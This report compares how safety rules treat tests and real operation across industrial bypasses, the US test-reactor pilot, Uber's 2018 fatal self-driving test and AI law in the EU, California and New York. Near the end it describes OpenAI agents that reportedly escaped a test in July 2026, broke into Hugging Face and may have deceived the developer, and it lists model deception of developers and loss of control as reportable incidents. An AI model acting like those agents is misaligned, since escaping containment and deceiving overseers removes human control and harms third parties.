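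These studies show why people bypass safeguards, but they do not measure how much bypassing falls when a manufacturer adds a suitable mode. Design also explains permanent bypasses less well than temporary ones. A fitter may tape down a switch to see inside the press for ten minutes, but that does not explain why the switch is still taped down a year later. Lüken and colleagues found that operators rated the danger of a bypass much lower than inspectors did, and that many faced no consequences. A company therefore needs suitable modes for the work and someone to check that the safeguards are restored afterwards.

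### Signs that a temporary exemption has become permanent

An inspector or manager can often find a permanent bypass by comparing records that different people keep.

| Record | Sign |
|---|---|
| Bypass register | An entry has passed its end date or never had one |
| Renewal forms | Each form gives the same reason and reports no progress |
| Start-up logs | Operators bypass the same function at every start, for longer than the procedure allows |
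| Work orders | The repair that would end the bypass is overdue, or nobody has ordered it |
| Control-system log | Bypasses are missing from the register, or someone used the login of a person who was off shift |
| Test records | Nobody tested the function after removing the bypass |
| Operating procedure | Operators no longer follow it, or it now includes a bypass that nobody reviewed |
| Hazard analysis | The analysts assumed that the function would work at times when operators bypass it |
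| Pre-startup safety review | Unfinished items have no due date |

A bypass made for a repair should end with the repair, so monitoring work orders is a good first step. BSEE's *Improperly Bypassed Safety Devices Poses Work and Environmental Hazards* advises offshore companies to do this and to make sure requested repairs happen on time.

Some of these signs can be harmless. A flame-sensor override is expected in the log at every furnace start, provided it ends within the planned time. An empty register does not prove good practice, because operators who use a supervisor's open login are unlikely to fill in a form.

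If operators really need the same bypass at every start, the company should fix the cause or put the new way of working through a full safety review. Bayer's engineers could have replaced the heater. They could also have studied whether it was safe to start feeding waste at 125°C and, if so, lowered the interlock's setting to match. Even at that lower setting, the interlock would have kept the feed valve shut at 65°C.

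## Telling a real test from a way around the rules

At Bayer's plant, a few operators took a shortcut that became routine. A whole organisation can also take advantage of a test, because many laws are more lenient towards tests than towards normal operation. If a company or government calls a project a test mainly to get that leniency, it is using the label to get around the rules.

Critics say the US government did this in 2025 and 2026 with a group of experimental nuclear reactors. A related problem arose in 2018, when Uber was running a real test of self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona but had removed several safeguards that protected other people. One of the cars killed a woman.

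### How a reactor's purpose decides its regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has overseen America's commercial reactors since 1975. The Department of Energy kept authority over its own reactors, used mainly for research and weapons work. Until recently, the department's safety rules covered only a handful of reactors on government property.

In May 2025 President Trump widened this authority with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). The order required the Energy Secretary to set up a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three. The goal was for each to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence.

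The order's argument rests on the reactors' purpose. Under US law, the NRC's authority covers reactors that demonstrate whether a design is suitable for commercial use. The order finds that advanced reactors are at an earlier stage, meant to establish whether the technology works at all. It therefore treats them as research under the Department's authority, provided the Department has enough control over them and they produce no commercial electricity. DGUV's view of trial operation also depends on what the machine is used for.

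The Department called the scheme the Reactor Pilot Program and chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. The companies pay all their own costs and get faster approval in return. About 30 of the Department's experts and around a dozen people on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs, roughly four reviewers per design.

The companies still had to pass safety reviews. According to the trade magazine POWER, the startup Valar Atomics got approval for its preliminary safety analysis in February 2026 and for its final one in April. It then went through a readiness review before starting its reactor, Ward 250, in June. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) notes that the Department's process shares many elements with the NRC's.

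### Safety rules rewritten in private

While the companies were preparing their designs, the Department was rewriting the rules that would apply to them. It must give public notice and take comments before changing a federal regulation, but not before changing its internal "orders". NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed in January that companies already had copies of more than a dozen new orders that the public didn't know existed. The Department told NPR that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort", but the copies NPR obtained were marked "Approved".

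By NPR's count, the Department had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Page counts are a weak measure of safety, since a short rule can be as strict as a long one. Some of the individual changes are more informative:

- The old orders prohibited radioactive discharges into public sewers, with limited exceptions. The new ones say that companies should avoid them.
- Companies no longer have to make one engineer responsible for each critical safety system.
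- They no longer have to keep radiation exposure as far below the legal limit as is reasonably achievable.
- A worker can receive a higher dose before an official accident investigation has to begin.

The Department said that it had removed only unnecessary requirements and had not compromised safety. Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, partly agreed. She thought the rule on reducing radiation exposure was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly, but she wanted the public to be able to discuss the changes. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, doubted that the cuts would even simplify the reviews, since the detailed rules had at least shown companies how to comply.

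In February 2026 the Department also created an exclusion from environmental review, which typically includes a public assessment of what a nuclear accident could do. Each company still has to ask for the exclusion, as NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* explains, so it works more like an exemption. The Department argued that these reactor designs have built-in safety features and contain a limited amount of radioactive material.

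Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that most of the designs had existed only on paper. He has a good point about the safety features, because one reason to run the test is to find out whether they work. The Department's point about radioactive material is stronger, at least for a reactor that never runs at significant power.

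### Four reactors by the deadline

| Reactor | First critical in 2026 | Place | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, by Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Ward 250, by Valar Atomics | 18 June | Emery County, Utah | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Unity, by Deployable Energy | 1 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
| Critical Test Reactor, by Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |

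The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had been asked for three reactors and had delivered four, which is a generous count. The order set up the pilot for reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Ward 250 was outside one. Unity belonged to a successor scheme. The Department also called Aalo's reactor "Aalo-X", but POWER describes it as a separate test reactor, with the full-power Aalo-X still under construction on the same plot.

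Mark-0, Ward 250 and Aalo's reactor all met the goal with zero-power tests, in which the chain reaction holds steady while releasing essentially no measurable energy. A reactor can be critical at any power, from a fraction of a watt to thousands of megawatts, because criticality only means that the chain reaction is steady.

This greatly reduces two hazards. One is the radioactive material that a reactor makes as it runs. Splitting about one gram of uranium into radioactive fragments produces one megawatt of heat for a day. A large power station producing 3,000 megawatts of heat therefore splits about 3 kilograms a day, whereas a reactor running at one watt would take about 2,700 years to split a gram. After a zero-power test, the core contains very few fragments that could escape.

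The other is the heat that those fragments give off after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown, this heat is roughly 6% of the earlier power. In the large station that is 180 megawatts, which can melt the fuel if the cooling fails. At Ward 250's initial test power of 100 kilowatts, it would be about 6 kilowatts, and after a zero-power test it is close to zero.

A zero-power test still needs a reliable way to stop the reaction, because power can surge if someone withdraws a control rod too far or the designers have misjudged how the core behaves.

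Zero-power tests also provide less evidence than power operation. They can show whether the designers predicted the chain reaction correctly, but not whether the cooling, controls and shielding work together when the reactor is hot. Valar called power operation "a massive leap in capability and complexity" and later attempted it. By late June, Ward 250 was producing tens of kilowatts of heat, according to Michigan Public's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026).

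### Using the results to license commercial reactors

The pilot reactors matter more if their approval makes it easier to build hundreds of others. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse analyses and test data from the Department's reactors when they apply for commercial licences. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. This should stop a company from using a zero-power test as evidence that its cooling system works at full power.

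Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, had raised the main objection in Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries* (2025), arguing that the NRC could consider the Department's work but had to do its own separate analysis. The NRC had said it would build on the Department's analysis, not repeat it, if that analysis was sound. After receiving 136 comments, the NRC added wording to the final rule to make clear that safety standards had not changed. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC also said nothing in the rule allows it to skip an independent review.

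That answers Macfarlane in principle, but an independent review requires people with the time and knowledge to do one. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs. Overworked reviewers are more likely to accept an analysis that another agency has already approved.

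More test reactors have followed, including one that the startup Oklo built in Texas, which went critical by early August. Oklo announced in November that the Department had cleared the reactor's last hold point, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026). News coverage up to early December appears to mention no accidents at any of the pilot reactors. That is mildly reassuring, but a few months of mostly low-power running can't reveal much about rare accidents.

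### The case for building prototypes

The best argument for the programme is that nuclear companies have too often skipped the prototype. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that the pilot moves designs from level 3 to level 5 or 6 on NASA's technology readiness scale, where a higher number means a more mature technology. It says many past projects jumped straight to level 8, a full-scale plant, so the first customer paid for every mistake. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, builders of two new reactors repeatedly had to stop, solve a problem and sometimes ask the regulator for approval before continuing.

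Valar's own development looks like a real test programme, and the company spent more on it than publicity alone would have required. Before Ward 250, it built a full-scale prototype without nuclear fuel and tested it with heat and pressure for five months. It then ran a zero-power core at Los Alamos National Laboratory in November 2025, with 10 critical arrangements and 26 that stayed below criticality.

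Lyman called the race to the deadline "essentially an exercise in public relations". He makes a more serious objection in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026), where he argues that the Department labelled these reactors as tests to get around the NRC's legal authority, and that the weaker rules may spread to commercial plants. Valar's founder, Isaiah Taylor, by contrast, says the NRC was never built for research and development.

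The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Prototypes can be valuable even if the Department is the wrong body to approve them. The Breakthrough Journal's argument supports building test reactors, but it does not explain why the public couldn't see the safety rules.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

Uber was testing its own automated driving system in a Volvo SUV on an 11.2-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona. The system did all the driving, and an operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk.

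The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its separate *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
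| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, then at other moments as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

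Uber had built the delay into the software because the system often detected hazards that weren't there. For one second after detecting an emergency, the system did not brake while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. This made some sense, since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash, but the delay used up most of the time that was left.

The software also would not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. Removing the delay alone would therefore have done little more than warn the operator a second sooner. If the car had braked throughout that second at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, it would have lost about 16 mph and hit Herzberg at about 23 mph.

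The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup turned them off whenever its system was driving. NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber also disabled emergency braking in its own system. NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gives Uber's reason as reducing erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the operator to do what both systems no longer did.

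Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, while companies such as GM's Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). A tablet had made the system easier to monitor, but the remaining operator had to monitor it alone. People who watch a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely checked the footage.

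The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's braking available while its system was driving, put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Its ability to run the test with these protections is strong evidence that the original test had not required going without them, though they may have added work and expense.

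American law already allows tests like Uber's. Manufacturers normally can't put vehicles on public roads unless they meet federal safety standards, but the U.S. Code lets established manufacturers road-test vehicles that don't comply if they agree not to sell them afterwards. This exception includes no conditions for protecting other road users. Uber probably didn't need it, because the Volvo was an ordinary production car and federal standards in 2018 did not require automatic emergency braking.

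### Does the deadline serve the test?

Some deadlines come from the test itself. If the crew can reach a sensor only during a plant's two-week shutdown, the test has to finish in those two weeks. A deadline from somewhere else is not necessarily bad, but a judge should ask what would happen if the crew missed it.

Nothing technical depended on starting three reactors by 4 July. Even the Breakthrough Journal concedes that the date was chosen for effect and met no specific need. It adds that the deadline helped some developers get moving, which is probably true. But the government also changed safety rules to fit the timetable.

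There is no public evidence that a reviewer approved an unsafe reactor to meet the date. Several companies missed it, including Oklo, whose reactor started weeks late, and Radiant, which expected in June that its reactor would not be critical in time. The Department had four reactors to announce, and would presumably have had more if it had been willing to approve reactors regardless of safety.

The NTSB did not list a deadline among the causes in Uber's case. A judge may suspect that a company in a competitive industry was in a hurry, but would need internal schedules or messages to show it.

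### Is the approver also the promoter?

Congress created the NRC partly because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted nuclear power and overseen its safety. Macfarlane called this a very strong conflict of interest. The Reactor Pilot Program partly recreates it, because the Department is responsible both for approving the reactors and for getting them built quickly.

At a meeting with company executives in June 2025, Department lawyer Seth Cohen said the safety officials would do "whatever we need" to keep the government from delaying criticality past the deadline. Each company also has a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, and every member of that team reports directly to the Energy Secretary. The Department told NPR that these teams have no authority over its safety reviewers. But under the executive order, the teams should include any part of the Department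 with the authority to oppose or approve an application, which casts doubt on that separation.

The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, sat on Oklo's board until he took office in February 2025. Oklo later won three places in the programme, one for a test version of a design that the NRC had rejected in 2022 because of gaps in its safety information. Oklo said that it had won the places through open competition and had continued its safety analyses throughout. Wright's former board seat deserves scrutiny but does not show that he influenced the selection.

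Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan and apply for permission to test, so Uber decided for itself whether its test was safe enough. Fortune reports that Uber's testing unit also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. An organisation that approves its own tests should at least give the decision to someone whose job does not depend on the project's progress.

### Are the rules public?

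The Department fails this test for the months when companies had the new orders and the public did not. Secrecy can be justified for details such as how guards protect nuclear fuel, but not for a rule on sewer discharges. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* reports that the Department later put the orders online, so outsiders can now compare them with the old versions. The Department told NPR about the posting in response to a freedom of information request. By then, at least two companies had completed their preliminary safety analyses.

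A secret rule is not necessarily unsafe, but outsiders cannot find errors in it before the test begins, and the companies that benefit from a weaker rule have little reason to point them out.

There were hardly any official rules for Uber to get around. The federal road-safety agency invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. The NTSB recommended making these assessments compulsory and having the agency evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to have experts review each company's plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators before granting a permit.

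### Who bears the risk?

The people who decide to run a test should not be able to pass most of its danger to others who gain nothing from it and have no say. Test pilots and patients in device trials agree to take part, but Herzberg and the other people who crossed the road along Uber's route did not. On one day in June 2018, officials counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on the stretch where she died, though a nearby concert may have raised the numbers.

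Herzberg was crossing illegally, which matters for deciding fault but much less for designing a test, because people often cross roads in the wrong place. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed its system's known limitations. Uber could have pulled a dummy with a bicycle across a closed track before trying the system on a public road at night. It would eventually have needed to test in real traffic, but it could have done so with working brakes and two operators.

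For the reactors, the risk to the public depends mainly on power, fuel and location. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer who supports the programme, points out that the worst possible accident is less severe at a smaller reactor. Lyman accepts that but worries about reactors close to towns with no plans for an off-site emergency. Towns can also grow around a remote site. The population of Idaho Falls, where the Idaho laboratory is based, has more than tripled since the site opened in 1949, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Feds exclude untested nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026).

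A zero-power test in a remote laboratory poses very little risk to the public, and the evidence does not show abuse in this case. The concern grows as companies raise the power and move to private land, especially if they have been excused from assessing what an accident could do to their neighbours.

### Is the "test" already doing commercial work?

The legal case for the Reactor Pilot Program depends on this question, because the order covers only reactors that do not produce commercial electricity. NPR's *A startup wants to build a massive nuclear-powered data center* (2026) describes a press event on 1 July at which Valar used Ward 250 to power a single microchip. The demonstration was publicity, but it was not commercial power in any ordinary sense.

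The order also distinguishes research from demonstrating that a reactor is suitable for commercial use, and some companies describe their projects in ways that sound much more like demonstration. Last Energy, another startup, is building its pilot around the same full-scale core as its commercial product and says this will validate "commercial-ready performance", according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*. The Department describes the programme as a way to fast-track commercial licensing. The research label fits a first zero-power experiment fairly well, but it is harder to defend for a full-scale copy of a commercial product.

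The companies can reply that every prototype helps to sell something eventually. Hoping to profit from the results later does not turn a test into commercial operation. Uber's test car was also a step towards a commercial service, but it was carrying no passengers when it hit Herzberg, and nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that Uber was using the test as cover for a taxi business.

A test reactor is harder to judge when it stays in place and becomes the product. Deep Fission, which plans to put reactors a mile underground, intends its demonstration reactor in Kansas to become a commercial unit with an NRC licence after initial tests. This is legitimate if the company gets the licence before it sells any power. It would be more suspicious if the company kept extending the tests while a customer waited to power a data centre next door. Carbon County, Utah, dealt with the problem in advance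 when it approved a campus of up to 120 Valar reactors in November 2026. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Nuclear Startup Wins Local Approval For Up To 120 Small Reactors* reports that, under the permit, Valar can't build a reactor there until the NRC licenses it.

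## Checking which AI rules apply before deployment

Much AI law, like the law on machines and test reactors, depends on whether a company is testing something or using it. The European Union's AI Act excludes most testing before release but sets conditions for tests on real people. Laws in California and New York cover some of what AI developers do before release, but they mostly require reports and let developers decide how to run their tests.

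### What the AI Act excludes

The AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed, and on deployers, who use it. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which include safety parts of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, have separate duties.

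Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development until someone places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. As in machinery law, placing on the market means first supply in the EU, and putting into service means first use for the intended purpose. Putting into service includes a company's own use, according to the definitions in *Article 60* on AI Act Explorer, a website that publishes the law.

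A company can therefore build a hiring tool, find that it ranks men above equally good women, and rebuild it before having to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Lawmakers explained in recital 25, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, that they wanted to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The exclusion applies if the company tests its tool on invented applicants, but separate rules apply if it tests the tool on real job seekers.

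Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This exclusion can continue after first use, so a university could spend years running a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks without coming under the Act. But a commercial coding assistant does not become exempt just because a scientist uses it in a laboratory. Under draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, the Act's transparency duties apply if anyone also uses a research system or its output outside research.

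Researchers may find these limits hard to apply. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, argue that the Act could apply to scientists in many cases despite the exclusions. The European Commission has received requests for clearer guidance on this, according to Interoperable Europe.

### Testing on real people

Article 60 allows a provider to test a high-risk system on real people before release if it meets many conditions. The provider must send a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with the law. The plan describes the test's aims, methods, location, participants and length. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not allow silent approval. This stops a slow authority from blocking tests, but it also lets a test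 begin before any official has read the plan.

The company must register the test in an EU database. It can run the test only for as long as it needs, up to six months, and can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. This is a weaker check than the US rule on trial burns, under which the regulator must approve the single extension allowed.

Participants must give informed consent before taking part. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, the company must tell them what the test is for, how long they will be in it and whom to contact. They can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Law enforcement is exempt from seeking consent when asking for it would make the test impossible.

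The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, and must tell participants how to request this. According to Hannes Snellman, people who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection. Before another business joins the test, the company must give it the information it needs to decide whether to take part.

Under the Act's definition, real-world testing does not count as putting a system into service as long as the company meets all of these conditions. A company that skips the consent forms may therefore have put its system into service, with all the duties that follow.

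Article 60 suits tests of a hiring tool much better than tests of whether an agent can carry out cyberattacks. It covers only tests of high-risk systems for their intended purpose, whereas a cyber evaluation measures what a general-purpose model could do if misused. Such an evaluation probably falls under the ordinary exclusion for testing, even if the testers give the agent open internet access. In that case, Article 60 would not require the testers to get consent from the people whose computers the agent might reach.

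### Regulatory sandboxes

A company can also test its system in a regulatory sandbox, where the authority supervises the work under a plan they have both agreed to. The plan includes safeguards and a time limit, and it can allow testing on real people. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

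Article 76, in the text published by SpringLex, lets authorities waive two of the conditions for real-world tests in a sandbox: the time limit and the special protection for vulnerable people. Relaxing the time limit makes sense when an authority is already supervising the test. But it is hard to see why a child or a disabled person would need less protection in a sandbox, so an authority should have a very good reason to waive that protection.

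### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It changed which products companies can test on real people and delayed many of the rules for finished systems. It did not change either research exclusion.

Article 60 originally covered only the listed uses, such as hiring, but it now also covers some regulated products, such as medical devices. Machinery went into a different group of products, which are mostly regulated under their own laws. A new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests for that group.

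Suppose the builder of the stamping line adds a camera system that uses AI to stop the press when it detects a hand. Under AI Act Explorer's *Article 60a*, a country must adopt a framework before it can allow real-world tests of such systems. The builder and the authority must then agree on a plan, and the authority's silence does not count as agreement. In a country without a framework, the builder cannot use this route and must look to machinery law instead.

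The main dates are now as follows, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Real-world testing | 2 August 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each country | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

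Until December 2027, a company that tests a hiring tool under Article 60 needs a plan, approval and consent, but because of the delay, a company that starts using the same tool without that test has none of the high-risk duties. If the tool is already in use by then, those duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. A careless company therefore has a reason to skip the test and rush the tool into use. Data-protection and discrimination law still apply, but neither requires this kind of test.

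### A hiring model in three steps

Suppose a retailer in the EU builds a model to rank job applicants in 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring have taken effect. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), by the lawyers Nance and Evans, explains that under the Commission's draft guidelines, ranking candidates is a high-risk use, but a tool that only schedules interviews or extracts details from CVs may be exempt.

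The retailer first runs the model on applications from past years and compares its rankings with the recruiters' decisions. Article 2(8) excludes this test because nobody is using the model to select applicants. If a recruiter used the new rankings to invite a rejected applicant back, the model would be in use for actual hiring, and the exclusion would probably no longer apply.

Data-protection law covers the old applications throughout. The retailer may also want to check whether the model disadvantages an ethnic group, which can require sensitive data. The amended Act allows the retailer to use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, such as invented or anonymised records, would not work. The retailer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

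The retailer next wants to try the model on people applying for jobs in its shops. It submits a plan on 1 March 2028 and hears nothing for 30 days. If national law allows silent approval, it can begin on 1 April. It must stop by 30 September, or by 31 March 2029 if it gives notice of an extension and explains why it needs one.

Consent is likely to be the hardest condition to meet, because people who need a job may not feel free to refuse. The retailer should offer applicants who refuse an equally good human review, and should avoid telling recruiters which applicants refused.

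The outcome may also be impossible to reverse. If the model ranks 200 applicants, the retailer interviews the top 20 and one of them gets the job, the retailer cannot easily compensate someone it wrongly ranked 150th. The retailer could instead let recruiters choose their 20 without seeing the rankings, then compare the two lists. The model would then not affect anyone's chances, but the retailer would not learn whether recruiters trust the rankings too much.

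A comparison like this may count as a real-world test, because the applicants are real and the vacancies are open. The retailer might argue that it doesn't, since nobody relies on the model, but should ask the authority before acting on that argument.

After the test, the retailer uses the model for all its hiring. This puts the model into service, even though the retailer has not sold it to anyone. The retailer is now both provider and deployer.

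Before this first use, the retailer must manage the model's risks, write technical documentation, declare that the model meets the requirements, add the CE mark and register the model. The CE mark is the label on products that comply with certain EU laws. As a deployer, the retailer must tell applicants about the AI and assign competent people to oversee it. The retailer must also report serious incidents. According to Latvijas Banka, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for systems like this one.

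According to the draft guidelines described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a recruitment tool stays in the high-risk category even if a recruiter makes the final choice or the tool is built on someone else's model. A retailer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to sift CVs can become a provider too.

### Whether internal use counts

The retailer's case is fairly easy because the model affects people outside the company and does the job it was built for. It is harder to say what the Act requires when an AI developer lets its own engineers use an unreleased model to write code or run experiments. This is called internal deployment.

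Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act generally applies to internal deployment. Apollo, which studies the risks of advanced AI, relies mainly on the words "own use" in the definition of putting into service. It reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, inside or outside the company. On this reading, an engineer who adjusts a model's training is still developing it, but one who has it fix the payroll software is using it.

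Apollo also reads the scientific exclusion narrowly. The Act does not define scientific research, so Apollo looks to EU chemicals law, which describes it as controlled, laboratory-scale work that does not aim at a product. A model trained to be deceptive solely to study how deception arises could qualify, but one that helps engineers build the next commercial product could not.

The main objection is that a developer could argue the Act doesn't apply to a general-purpose model it keeps to itself. The Act's article on scope mentions putting *systems* into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo replies that engineers almost always use a model through a larger system, and that under recital 97 a model in such a system counts as placed on the market.

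That reply is weaker than Apollo suggests. Under the same recital, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to providing a product or service to others. However, Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines list some internal use as a way of placing a model on the market. Much may therefore depend on whether writing code for the next commercial model is "essential" to providing it.

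A developer that later releases its model may have duties for another reason. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a general-purpose model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, and that the provider's duties apply throughout. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing risks that come from development. The Commission's view is difficult to reconcile with an exclusion for testing before release, and it leaves open whether the duties apply to a model that the developer never releases.

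Apollo calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to models used only inside the company that developed them. Its full legal analysis, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), examines the arguments on both sides. The question became more pressing after the July 2026 incidents. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role in one of them to an internal-only research model. A developer takes a legal risk if it assumes the Act cannot apply because it has not sold the model.

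### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training the retailer's hiring model would take far fewer.

Some of the law's duties apply whether or not the developer releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must assess and manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must send the state a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

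They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect the weights of unreleased models (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law?*). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to keep a cyber classifier on during a test, so a developer needs no exemption from either law to switch it off. But a large developer in California has to follow its own framework. If it committed in that framework to keep a safeguard on during internal tests, switching it off could break the law.

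New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same kind of framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but it gives developers much less time to report an incident.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
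| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| First annual summary of incidents by the state | 2027 | 2028 |

The New York dates and deadlines come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer can amend its report to New York if it later learns more, which makes the short deadline easier to meet. The public may learn little from incident reports or internal-use assessments, because New York exempts both from its public-records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

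### Which test incidents a developer must report

Both states, and Illinois in its SB 315, use the same four categories of reportable incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

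The last category has an exception for evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. This is sensible because researchers who set up a scenario to see whether a model will deceive them should not have to report each time it does. But a test of hacking skill is not designed to produce deception, so if a model deceived its developer during one, the incident could still be reportable.

Even so, a serious escape from a test might not be a reportable incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) discusses the OpenAI agents that left a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to make them do so. But the financial damage was limited, and it would be hard to show that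 the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to judge how dangerous an incident was before the government can get the information it needs to make that judgment. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. This would produce more reports of minor events, but the reports would be quick to write.

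In current reports, a developer gives only the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to Mayer Brown (2025). Officials would not learn from these how the testers had isolated the agents or how long the developer took to notice the escape.

### Federal access before release

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their developers release them. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

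The government has also used other powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

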